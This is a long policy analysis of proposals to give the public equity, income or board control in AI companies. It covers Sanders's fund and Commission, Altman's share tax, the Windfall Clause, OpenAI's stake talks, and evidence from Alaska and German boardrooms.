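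Norway also invests its oil money in thousands of companies around the world, so its fund does not depend only on the price of oil. Sanders's fund would hold only AI businesses, and could diversify only by selling shares or reinvesting income that Congress did not spend. Its value would also depend on whether his other proposals passed. In the press release for the bill, he says Americans must be able to slow AI down. His moratorium on data centres and the Sanders–Casar pause could both lower the companies' value and reduce the annual payments. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous might gladly accept smaller payments, but it is difficult to promise people both $1,000 a year and a much slower industry.

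### The bill's prospects

The U.S. Senate bill, S. 4825, has not advanced since its introduction. Sanders had no cosponsors when he announced it, though he said he was discussing it with other senators. Roll Call judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. Like his other bills, it will lapse when this Congress ends, and he would have to reintroduce it.

The companies might accept some public ownership, but not of half their stock. Altman asked to meet Sanders in June and told him that he agreed the public should hold equity in AI companies but could not support a 50 per cent stake. Sanders called it a good discussion, but complained that talking to AI companies is very hard because they can spend huge sums to defeat any candidate who wants to regulate them.

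## Smaller public stakes and payments without control

Sam Altman and others have proposed giving citizens a right to income from AI companies through shares, donations or a yearly payment, while leaving control of the companies largely unchanged. In June, Altman told Bernie Sanders that the public should own part of the companies, but not half, a position he had taken in print five years earlier.

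### Altman's yearly tax in shares

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) proposed an American Equity Fund. Companies above a certain value would pay it 2.5 per cent of their market value every year in shares, and owners of private land would pay 2.5 per cent of its value in dollars. The fund would distribute the shares and dollars to all citizens over 18. Altman preferred the payment in shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, delay them or move them abroad. He also wanted citizens to gain when share prices rose.

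The yearly payment to each adult would be:

payment = 2.5% × (value of companies + value of land) ÷ number of adults

Altman started with US companies worth $50 trillion and land worth $30 trillion. He assumed that both values would double within ten years and that the tax would lower them by 15 per cent, leaving $85 trillion and $51 trillion. A 2.5 per cent tax on the total would raise $3.4 trillion, or about $13,600 for each of 250 million adults (Altman gives about $13,500). Roughly $8,500 would come from companies, in shares, and $5,100 from land, in cash. The estimate is somewhat high because it counts every US company, although the tax would exempt smaller ones.

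A company that paid the 2.5 per cent annual tax by issuing new shares would give up about 22 per cent of its ownership in ten years and half in 28. Sanders would take half at once and give the votes to a commission. Altman would divide the shares among 250 million accounts but proposed no body to vote them together, so citizens could own much of a company without being able to direct it.

He proposed phasing in the tax, with the full rate applying only after the economy had grown by 50 per cent. He also wanted a constitutional amendment to stop voters from repeatedly raising their own payments. He acknowledged that companies might pay money out to shareholders instead of reinvesting it. Congress has not come close to passing such a tax.

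### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI companies make a binding commitment in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. The amount depends on a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket.

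| Profits as a share of world output | Share of those profits donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

One proposal gives the example of a company that makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion) and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10 per cent of its profit. Shared equally among a world population of 10 billion, that would be about $49 each.

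The clause would raise very little before then. World output is now around $120 trillion, so a company with $200 billion in profits would owe 1 per cent of the $80 billion above the first threshold. That is $800 million, or about 10 cents for each person alive.

The promise is legal partly because the windfall is remote. American directors must act in their company's interests, but courts allow charitable giving and judge a commitment by its expected cost when it is made. For a firm with a 1 per cent chance of reaching such profits, O'Keefe and colleagues put that cost at about $650 million, some 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Their 10 per cent discount rate seems to imply a figure closer to $1.1 billion, though a large company could afford either. A company that waited until the windfall was likely would find the promise much harder to justify to its shareholders.

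Governments could instead tax such profits and let elected politicians spend them. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but they argue that the clause needs the consent of only one company, not a political majority, and that it can send money to countries that have no AI industry to tax. They worry that companies would use accounting tricks or break the promise, and they concede that good drafting would only partly prevent this. They leave open who would distribute the money.

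No leading developer is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. The nearest equivalent was OpenAI's old limit on investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI dropped the limit in its 2025 restructuring, when very large profits had become much more likely. That is a bad sign for such promises, although the OpenAI Foundation received ordinary stock instead, which also gains from very large profits.

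### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund and the 5 per cent talks

OpenAI returned to the subject in April 2026 with a twelve-page policy paper on preparing for superintelligence. According to The Decoder, the paper proposes higher capital gains taxes on top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings, trials of a four-day week and a Public Wealth Fund. The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. It could buy shares in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens.

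OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) does not specify where the fund's money would come from. According to Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, it only recommends that policymakers and AI companies work out together how to "seed" the fund. The paper describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers to receive grants of up to $100,000.

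A donation of OpenAI stock emerged that month as a possible source of money. White House officials had been discussing it with Altman for over a year, according to CNBC reporting cited in Deutscher's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the stake at between 1 and 5 per cent. In July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) still described the talks as early.

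President Trump confirmed the discussions on 5 June. He told reporters that under one idea "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies", and that on economics he and Sanders "aren't that far apart". Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, quotes him saying "It would be a beautiful thing" and attributes the change partly to pressure from Trump's own supporters, who had turned against the AI companies. Later that month Trump said a public stake would make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

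Trump did not explain how the public would receive its share. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, pointed out that no legal mechanism existed. The government has ways to accept gifts, so Trump could perhaps have taken the shares on his own authority. But he would have needed a law to send out the payments, because the Constitution does not let a president spend Treasury money without an appropriation by Congress.

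Neither side appears to have announced a deal by early December. OpenAI kept selling stock to private investors. During the delay, the value of the proposed gift, 5 per cent of the company, rose from about $42 billion in June to about $62 billion in November.

### Anthropic's policy options

In October 2025, Anthropic published a list of possible responses to AI's economic effects, grouped by how severe the disruption might be. For mild disruption, it listed training grants and tax incentives for employers to keep and retrain staff. For moderate disruption, it added help for displaced workers and taxes on computing or tokens. It listed national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI only for the fastest change, along with value-added taxes and low taxes on business wealth. Anthropic presented the list as ideas for research and debate and did not commit to any of them.

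Anthropic has been less willing than OpenAI to offer its own stock. Trump named it as one of the companies in which the government might take a stake, but Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that the company was "sitting it out". In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that he and his co-founders had instead pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. That could be a very large sum, but the founders will choose who receives it, so nobody else gains a right to income.

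If AI companies succeed, their shares will cost the public much more by the time disruption is severe than they do now. The case for waiting until then is still reasonable, because a fund would be unnecessary if AI created as many good jobs as it destroyed.

### What 5 per cent of OpenAI would pay

OpenAI's latest funding round reportedly valued it at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). A 5 per cent stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $184 for each of 340 million Americans. The government could pay that out only once, by selling the whole stake. If it kept the stake and paid out 5 per cent of its value each year, the rate in Sanders's bill, each person would get about $9 a year.

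| Plan | Total paid | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's 2021 forecast | $3.4 trillion a year | $13,500 a year per adult, mostly in shares |
| Sanders's fund at 5% a year | $350 billion a year | $1,030 a year |
| 5% of OpenAI, sold at once | $62.5 billion once | $184 once |
| 5% of OpenAI, paying out 5% a year | $3.1 billion a year | $9 a year |
| 1% of OpenAI, paying out 5% a year | $0.6 billion a year | $2 a year |

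Even $9 might be hard to collect. The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round* reports that Altman had said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, so the government would have had to find private buyers for any shares it wanted to sell. Even if other companies contributed 5 per cent stakes too, paying every American $1,000 a year at the same rate would require the companies to be worth about $136 trillion in total, far more than all the listed companies in the United States.

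The gift would also take money from a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. If OpenAI issued new shares to the government, every existing owner would bear part of the cost. If the Foundation still owned about 26 per cent of the company, about $16 billion of the $62.5 billion would come from it. The Foundation already has to use its wealth for the public good, so Americans would gain somewhat less than $62.5 billion.

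### Capital for everyone

Some supporters of wider ownership would give people assets instead of a yearly payment, an approach usually called universal basic capital. Each person would have an account holding a range of investments and would keep the growth. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, a think tank that promotes the idea. He argues for it by pointing out that the richest tenth of Americans own 93 per cent of all equities, and suggests that a share tax like Altman's could fund the accounts.

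A 2025 US law created a small version of this for children. It gives $1,000 to every American child born from 2025 to 2028, in an account that must invest in US share funds. The child generally can't use the money before turning 18, when it would be worth about $3,400 if it grew by 7 per cent a year. About 3.6 million babies are born in the US each year, so a $62.5 billion stake could pay for about 17 years of such deposits. A stake that is trivial when shared among everyone could therefore make a noticeable difference to one age group.

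Personal accounts are harder for a later government to take back than a promise of future payments. But people who own assets can sell them too early. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many of them, short of cash, sold theirs cheaply to buyers who went on to control the companies. For a similar reason, Altman would have banned people from selling or borrowing against their future payments. The accounts also wouldn't give their owners much say in the companies, because the managers of a share fund normally cast its votes.

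### Evidence from Alaska

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The money comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil income and held more than $80 billion in 2025. That is more than the proposed OpenAI stake is worth, for a state of about 740,000 people. A national fund with as much money per person would need about $37 trillion.

In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied whether the dividend made people stop working. They used a weighted average of other states to stand in for Alaska without the dividend, choosing the weights so that the average resembled Alaska before 1982. They then compared the two until 2014, using a national household survey. The dividend had no measurable effect on the share of people in work, but it increased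 the share working part-time by 1.8 percentage points, a rise of about 17 per cent.

Some people probably did work less. Jones and Marinescu think others found jobs because residents spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants, and employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell elsewhere. This is good evidence that a payment of one or two thousand dollars does not make large numbers of people stop working. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of $13,500, which some people could nearly live on, and no evidence about whether a dividend can replace wages once employers no longer need workers.

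But the dividend's history suggests that such income is not very secure. In 2016 the governor, facing a budget deficit, vetoed about half the money for it. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend formula in state law did not guarantee payment, because legislators must approve the money each year like any other spending. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, though the formula would have given about $3,800. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, and prices have more than tripled since. Alaskans value the payment highly and can vote out politicians who cut it, but their legislators have spent most of the money on other things.

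### Sharing the gains without sharing decisions

Noreena Hertz, who leads research on AI at the UCL Policy Lab, sums up the technology leaders' offer as "they keep the means of production, we get allowances." She doubts that the allowances would be generous, because people who have secured great wealth rarely volunteer to share it. She also asks who would pay people in countries without leading AI companies, and suggests an international fund financed by a levy on the largest firms. She argues that even a comfortable income would not be enough, because people also want to be needed and to have power over the systems that shape their lives.

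Hertz is a little unfair to Altman's 2021 plan when she writes that he wants to socialise only the returns, because the plan would have given citizens a large part of the companies' stock over time. Her criticism fits the 2026 talks much better, because a 5 per cent shareholder could not block any of OpenAI's plans. The government has already accepted a passive role at Intel. When it took about 10 per cent of the chip maker in 2025, it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

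A stake might also give the company political protection. OpenAI has a lot to gain from a friendly government, and in 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. *Democratising AI* (2023) says one advantage of voluntary profit-sharing is that laboratories can show their commitment to the common good, but a company can also use it to argue that it needs less regulation. The timing of the talks is only weak evidence of such a motive. They became public as political pressure on the industry rose, but they had apparently started more than a year earlier, long before Sanders announced his bill.

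A 5 per cent stake would be too small by itself to make voters protective of the companies. If a strict safety law cut OpenAI's value by a fifth, each American's yearly payment would fall from about $9.20 to $7.35. Officials are more likely to be swayed, because the government's stake would lose $12.5 billion on paper, and a president who had promised to make people rich would have to explain the loss. A payment large enough to replace a wage could sway voters too, because someone who relied on $13,500 a year would have good reason to oppose any law that threatened it.

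There is a hint of this in Alaska, where voters in 2020 rejected higher taxes on the largest oil fields by about 58 per cent to 42. But the vote can't show how much the dividend mattered, because the oil industry also provides jobs there and spent heavily on the campaign, and the dividend now depends more on worldwide investments than on local drilling.

Defenders of small stakes can reply that owning shares does not stop Congress from banning superintelligence or imposing strict liability, so the public could receive income while AI companies remain under legal duties. A fund that held thousands of companies, as OpenAI's paper suggests, would give citizens less reason to protect any one of them. A voluntary gift also avoids a constitutional dispute over taking half a company, and a family that needs money may reasonably prefer a modest payment soon to a share of control that never arrives.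 These are good reasons to accept a stake, but a stake is a poor substitute for the democratic support that the Declaration demands when AI transforms work and society.

### The libertarian objection

Libertarians object to public stakes of any size. In their view, a government that owns part of a company will be tempted to steer contracts towards it and treat its rivals worse, and managers will make decisions to please politicians instead of customers. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute made this argument about Intel. A small, passive stake reduces the problem but does not remove it, because even without a board seat, the government wants its shares to rise and also regulates the company. Libertarians can also question how voluntary a donation is when the company depends on the recipient for permits and contracts.

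In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) reply that governments across Europe and Asia own parts of major companies, and that the real issue is whether the public gets a meaningful say in how a few firms remake work and public debate. They add that the Intel stake is now worth five times what the government paid. The profit is welcome, but one successful investment does not show that officials choose well or that Intel's competitors have not suffered. Wilkins and Tucker themselves criticise the Trump administration for making such deals with little or no public debate.

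Personal accounts would meet part of the libertarian objection, since citizens would own the shares and officials could not use them to influence the company. But they would not satisfy someone who objects to taxes paid in shares, or give the public the say that Wilkins and Tucker want.

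## Public votes and worker seats in AI companies

Payments and personal accounts would not change who makes decisions at AI companies. Bernie Sanders wants a federal commission to vote half of each company's shares. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who ran for the Senate in Michigan, wants the public to choose most of the directors. In many German companies, employees elect part of the board. All these arrangements take some control away from investors, but the presidential appointees, voters or employees who gain it may want very different things from an AI company.

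### Sanders's Commission

The fund bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in June would give the votes to a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI inside the Treasury. The president would appoint the commissioners from congressional leaders' lists, with the Senate's consent. The Senate majority leader would list candidates for the chair and for three reserved seats, covering labour, AI expertise, and public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would list candidates for the vice-chair and for two reserved seats, one for an experienced manager of public funds and one for a privacy expert. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party.

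Both leaders who write the lists come from their chamber's majority. If one party controlled Congress, it would write all seven lists, and would only have to consult senior members of the other party about the reserved seats. The limit of four would still leave three seats for outsiders, but a president could fill them with like-minded independents. Commissioners would serve five years. The bill does not stagger their terms, so the first seven could all leave at about the same time and let one president choose their replacements. The bill also sets no deadline for the lists, so a Speaker who disliked the Commission could keep three seats empty by not submitting lists for them.

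Commissioners could not own shares in the companies, could not have worked for one in the previous two years, and could not join one for five years afterwards. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank these goals, and they will often conflict. For example, a new data centre might strengthen a company's finances but harm the environment, and the commissioners could defend voting for or against it.

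The Commission would also place representatives on company boards. These representatives could pursue the five goals even at the expense of profit, and nobody could sue them for it. Without that protection, an investor would probably sue a director who voted to delay a lucrative product. But because the goals are so vague, the protection is very broad.

### What half the votes can block

According to Sanders's summary for the U.S. Senate, the Commission would use its shares to "block decisions that hurt the American people", but shares alone would block fewer decisions than this suggests. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, shareholders elect directors and vote on most mergers, on selling most of the company's assets and on changes to its charter. The last three require more than half of all the votes, so an owner of exactly 50 per cent can block any of them but needs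 another shareholder's support to pass one. Managers, supervised by the board, normally decide on training runs, product releases, layoffs and military contracts without a shareholder vote.

The Commission would therefore need a majority of directors. By default, the candidates with the most votes win. Suppose the fund holds 100 million of Larkfield's 200 million votes after the tax. If private shareholders cast only 80 million votes, all for rival candidates, the Commission's candidates win every seat. If a founder and a few investors hold the other 100 million and vote together, the result is a tie, and a Delaware court might have to appoint a custodian to run the company. A 50 per cent stake therefore gives the Commission almost complete control unless the other owners unite against it.

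The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objects that the bill would override the bylaws under which boards or shareholders usually approve new stock. A further objection, which the Forum does not make, is that the fund would receive half of every class of shares. Read literally, that includes the special shares through which the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose directors. The Commission would then share the power to choose directors equally with each of these bodies, which already exist to restrain the companies, and could deadlock with either.

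### El-Sayed's public majority

El-Sayed's platform would avoid the tie by giving the public a majority of board seats. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* proposes that people elected by the public or appointed by public bodies hold "50%+1" of the seats at frontier AI companies, or five on a board of nine. The law would guarantee this majority regardless of who owned the shares, so it would not depend on Sanders's fund, which El-Sayed also supports. He would also make every frontier laboratory a public benefit corporation with "First, do no harm" in its charter, and permanently bar public directors from working for a major technology company after they leave the board.

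He does not specify who would appoint the directors or how an election would work. A president who could appoint five of OpenAI's nine directors would have more direct power over the company than Sanders's Commission would. A national election would spread that power among voters, but few of them would know the candidates, and the companies could spend heavily to help the ones they liked.

El-Sayed also wants Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta to sell their controlling interests in AI developers within a set period. He criticizes Google's stake in Anthropic and Microsoft's in OpenAI, but neither is a majority stake, so his rule might not apply to them. It would mainly affect laboratories that the technology companies own outright, such as Google DeepMind. Sanders's separation rule would also cover minority stakes.

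His precedents are weaker than he suggests. He writes that Norway holds board seats in the energy company Equinor. The Norwegian state owns about two-thirds of the company, but it acts through shareholders' meetings and keeps ministers and officials off the board. He also cites the Federal Reserve, but its governors appoint only three of the nine directors at each regional bank, and commercial banks elect the other six. His remaining example is state utility commissions, which veto companies' decisions as outside regulators. None of these gives public appointees a majority on a private company's board.

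El-Sayed won the open Senate seat in Michigan. The Associated Press called the race in the early hours of 4 November (*Abdul El-Sayed defeats Mike Rogers in Michigan U.S. Senate race*, 2026), and Guillen (2026), in *El-Sayed becomes first Muslim U.S. senator*, described the result as a major victory for progressives. He can introduce his plan himself when the new Congress meets in January. His win is weak evidence of what Michigan voters think of public directors, since people choose a senator for many reasons.

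### What the unions want

AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* (2026), which the union federation's convention adopted in June, demands that public and private employers bargain over the development and deployment of AI at work. It calls for workers to have a place in "all stages of the innovation process" and a share of the economic gains, but the federation has not asked for board seats. An earlier statement of principles, AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also asks for advance notice of job losses, a right to override AI decisions without retaliation, and a role for unions in taxpayer-funded AI research.

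AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler was sceptical when Semafor reporter Mueller asked whether AI companies should give the government equity. She said this had not "necessarily been our vision" of a better economy, and that Trump's similar schemes never seemed to help workers. She agreed with Mueller's suggestion that how companies create the returns matters more than the returns themselves. She also opposed a moratorium on data centres, so Sanders cannot count on the AFL-CIO to support two of his main proposals.

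Bargaining has a major advantage over public directors because it can reach the workers whom AI might replace. A union of bookkeepers could negotiate notice periods, retraining or limits on automated accounts with their employer. But only about 6 per cent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and an employer that agrees to keep its bookkeepers may lose business to one that does not. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* examines two remedies that would put competing employers under the same rules: sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement covers a whole industry, and industry standard boards, which set minimum conditions for an industry. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, part of a series that the AFL-CIO Tech Institute helps to produce, argues more generally that workers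 need countervailing power as employers deploy AI.

Some American politicians have proposed putting workers' representatives on company boards. A 2018 bill by Elizabeth Warren would have let employees elect at least 40 per cent of the directors of companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. At Larkfield, such a rule would give votes to engineers and sales staff but not to the bookkeepers whose jobs the company's software threatens. Many employees of AI companies also own stock, so they gain from fast growth much as investors do.

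### Evidence from German boardrooms

The best evidence on worker directors comes from a change in German law. Until 1994, almost every German stock corporation had to let employees elect a third of its supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. That August, the government removed this duty for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees. Existing corporations had to keep their worker directors, so two similar companies that registered a few months apart could have different boards for decades.

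*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared corporations founded shortly before the reform with those founded shortly after. Because older and younger companies might differ anyway, it made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect. If, for example, the older corporations had 30 per cent more capital than the younger ones, but the older limited liability companies had only 10 per cent more, the worker directors would account for the remaining 20 percentage points.

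Jäger, Schoefer and Heining found that companies with worker directors had around 40 to 50 per cent more fixed assets than companies without them. Economists have often predicted the opposite, that owners will invest less where workers have power, because workers could claim the returns once the owners had spent the money. One explanation for the finding is that regular contact between owners and workers makes long-term investment easier to agree on. Another is that workers use their seats to press for investment because they could lose their jobs if the firm declines. Companies with worker directors also outsourced less. Worker directors did not raise wages and had no clear effect on profits.

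This is good evidence against the claim that worker directors deter investment, at least when they are a minority. The effect of giving workers more seats is less clear. In German companies with over 2,000 employees, worker representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory board, though the chair, whom shareholders can choose, breaks ties. Gorton and Schmid (2004) estimated that the stock market valued such companies about 31 per cent lower than companies where workers had a third of the seats. Their comparison is weaker than the one around 1994, because the law assigns the larger share of seats to larger companies, which differ in other ways.

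The findings carry over to AI companies only in part. The companies around the 1994 cut-off were mostly small, and German unions negotiate many wages for whole industries, which may be why the directors made no difference to pay. Worker directors at an American company would not have those agreements behind them. More importantly, the study measured pay and investment, not safety or harm to outsiders. At an AI laboratory, more investment would mean more data centres and probably faster development, so the investment result is discouraging for anyone who wants worker directors to slow the race to superintelligence.

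### The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust

OpenAI and Anthropic already have bodies that can appoint directors without owning most of the company. The table compares them with the proposals.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's Commission | The president and Senate, from congressional leaders' lists | Half the shareholders' votes |
| El-Sayed's public directors | Voters or public bodies | Just over half the board |
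| Worker directors in mid-sized German companies | Employees | A third of the supervisory board |
| OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation's existing directors | Appointment of OpenAI's directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Appointment, eventually, of most of Anthropic's directors |

In November 2023, before OpenAI's restructuring, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board did not need investors' permission. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit. Many of them expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

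Sanders's Commission could face the same threat if it dismissed a popular chief executive. The threat would be weaker because the Commission would also own half of any other large American AI company that offered the staff jobs, but it could not stop them from leaving for London or founding a company too small to tax. The episode also suggests how worker directors at an AI laboratory might have voted.

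OpenAI's nonprofit fared better in a later dispute. At the end of 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. These officials owned no shares and chose no directors, but they put pressure on OpenAI because they could have gone to court to protect the charity's assets.

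Anthropic's Trust has appointed directors, including the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, but it is not known to have overruled the company's management. A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. During the company's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026, Dario Amodei announced its position, and the Trust had little visible role. Trustees may have influenced him in private, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the Trust would oppose management, because it has never publicly done so.

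### A safety vote that costs each citizen $200

Citizens who share in AI companies' income may also object when the public's representatives act cautiously. Suppose the Commission forces a long delay in the most advanced systems and AI shares fall by 20 per cent. The $7 trillion fund would shrink to $5.6 trillion. If the fund pays out 5 per cent a year, the total payout would fall from $350 billion to $280 billion. Each person's yearly payment would fall by about $206, from about $1,030 to $824, and a family of four would lose more than $800 a year.

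The delay may be well worth the lost payments. US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $14 million, so spending $70 billion a year is worthwhile if it prevents about 5,000 deaths a year. For a disaster that could kill all 340 million Americans, the delay would be justified if it reduced the yearly risk by about 1 in 68,000. Private investors would lose as much as the fund, and counting their losses too would double the required reduction to about 1 in 34,000, which is still small.

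But people would notice the smaller payment and could not see a disaster that had been avoided. Commissioners don't face elections, but the leaders who list candidates do, and those leaders could promise to restore the money. The bill helps a little because it directs the Commission to keep companies solvent rather than maximise their profits, so commissioners could legally accept the loss. If the companies paid only 0.5 per cent in dividends and the fund sold no shares, each person would lose about $21 a year, and the pressure would be much weaker.

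The bill's voting rules create another obstacle to a slowdown. The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* predicts that AI companies would act in concert if the government had a stake in all of them. To prevent this, the bill would bar the Commission from voting in any way that coordinates the conduct of competitors, or has that effect. This would protect customers from higher prices, but it would also seem to rule out one of the best uses of common ownership, telling all the leading laboratories to slow down together.

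In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team is more careful when it is less worried about a rival winning. Someone who owns half of every team has little reason to care which one wins, so common ownership could greatly reduce the pressure to race. Under the current bill, the Commission could slow Larkfield down only by letting its rivals overtake it. Congress could add an exception for safety limits, but judges would then have to distinguish real safety limits from agreements that mainly kept prices high.

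### The government as owner and regulator

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute argues that the government cannot regulate AI companies neutrally if it owns part of them. Leddy quotes his list of the government's other roles: "It buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them." The government can also prosecute or subsidise them. If an official fined Larkfield $10 billion, the public fund would lose up to $5 billion.

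Public votes and worker seats can fail to prevent large job cuts, as they did at Volkswagen. Wilkins and Tucker list it among well-known European companies partly owned by public agencies, and they credit such ownership with limiting the offshoring of jobs. The German state of Lower Saxony has a fifth of Volkswagen's votes and two of the 20 seats on its supervisory board. Workers have ten more seats, so the state's and workers' representatives together can outvote those of the other shareholders. During a crisis in late 2024, Volkswagen agreed to cut more than 35,000 jobs by 2030 without dismissals for economic reasons, and unions avoided the immediate closure of any German plant.

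Neither the state nor the workers stopped Volkswagen from cheating in emissions tests on about 11 million cars. American regulators, whose governments owned no part of the company, exposed the cheating in 2015. Lower Saxony's premier, who sat on the supervisory board, let Volkswagen check a draft of his speech about the scandal before he gave it. He said he wanted to get the facts and the law right, but few people would be comfortable if the head of an AI regulator let an AI company check a speech like that. Volkswagen is only one company, but its case supports DeHaven's worry and suggests keeping the regulator separate from whoever votes the shares.

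The United States has recently tried control without ownership. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the federal government received a "golden share", which gives it a veto over decisions such as closing certain plants. It resembles Larkfield's imaginary special share. Within months the administration pressed U.S. Steel to keep processing steel at a mill in Illinois, and the company agreed. The veto worked quickly and saved jobs, at least for a time. But Trump holds this power while he is president, and he can use it without a vote in Congress or a hearing.

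DeHaven (2026), in *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders’s Sovereign Wealth Fund*, expects Republican criticism of Sanders to be unconvincing after Trump's own deals. A post from the Cato Institute (2026) warns that both men risk turning AI policy into "a vehicle for state control". The Hoover Institution traces this worry to the 1930s, when Congress planned a large reserve fund for Social Security and largely abandoned the idea within four years. People asked then, as they do now, who would vote any government-held shares and whether political aims would shape commercial decisions.

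### David Sacks and the Pentagon dispute

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has warned that government control of AI could lead to a "CCP-style social credit system", Asianet Newsable reported. The phrase refers to the Chinese Communist Party and to China's schemes for rating and blacklisting people and companies. Ma (2026) noted in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Sacks was warning against nationalisation just as Trump was hinting that he liked the idea of public stakes.

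Directors who controlled a chatbot company could change what it records, what it refuses to discuss and whom it gives data to, even though the bill does not give commissioners access to anyone's chatbot conversations. Many people tell chatbots things they would not tell a government, so Sacks's warning deserves an answer even from those who find the comparison with China exaggerated.

A dispute in 2026 showed how a government might use such power. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally used for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued. In March a federal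 judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding them probably illegal retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law.

The government did all this without owning any of Anthropic, so keeping shares out of public hands does not prevent abuse. But Anthropic could refuse and go to court because the government did not control its board. A president who controlled most of the directors could have gotten them to accept the Pentagon's terms and drop the lawsuit. Sanders's bill might even protect directors who did so. They could say that surveillance served public safety, one of the five goals, and nobody could challenge their decision for advancing that goal.

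Supporters of public control can fairly reply that private control offers no guarantee either. On the day of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the terms ruled out domestic mass surveillance, but critics doubted the wording was strong enough. Citizens had no vote on either company's decision. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) accepts that concentration of power among technology oligarchs is the most urgent risk from AI, but disputes that taking half the stock is the right response.

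### Whether commissioners could keep their jobs

Much depends on whether a president could dismiss commissioners who resisted him. The bill would allow dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress used the same words to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, and the Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

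The Court has since become much less willing to uphold such protection. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it struck down similar protection for the single director of a consumer agency and said the 1935 exception covered multi-member expert bodies without substantial executive power. In 2025 it let Trump remove members of two labour boards while they challenged their dismissals. Later that year it let him remove Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission itself, and agreed to reconsider the 1935 decision.

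Sanders's Commission would have seven members and a balance of parties, which helps the case for protecting them from removal. But it would sit inside the Treasury, manage $7 trillion of federal property and direct some of the most important companies in the country. The Court would probably regard that as executive power. In its 2025 orders, the Court suggested that the Federal Reserve might be different because it is a "quasi-private" body with a unique history, and a new commission would hardly fit that description. It would be unwise to design the Commission assuming that its members could defy a president and stay in office.

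If they could not, most of the other safeguards would weaken too. A president might dismiss six commissioners and leave their seats empty, which the party limit would not prevent. The Senate could refuse to confirm replacements but could not reinstate those he dismissed. The bans on owning shares and taking jobs in the industry would still deter bribery, but they would not protect commissioners from political pressure.

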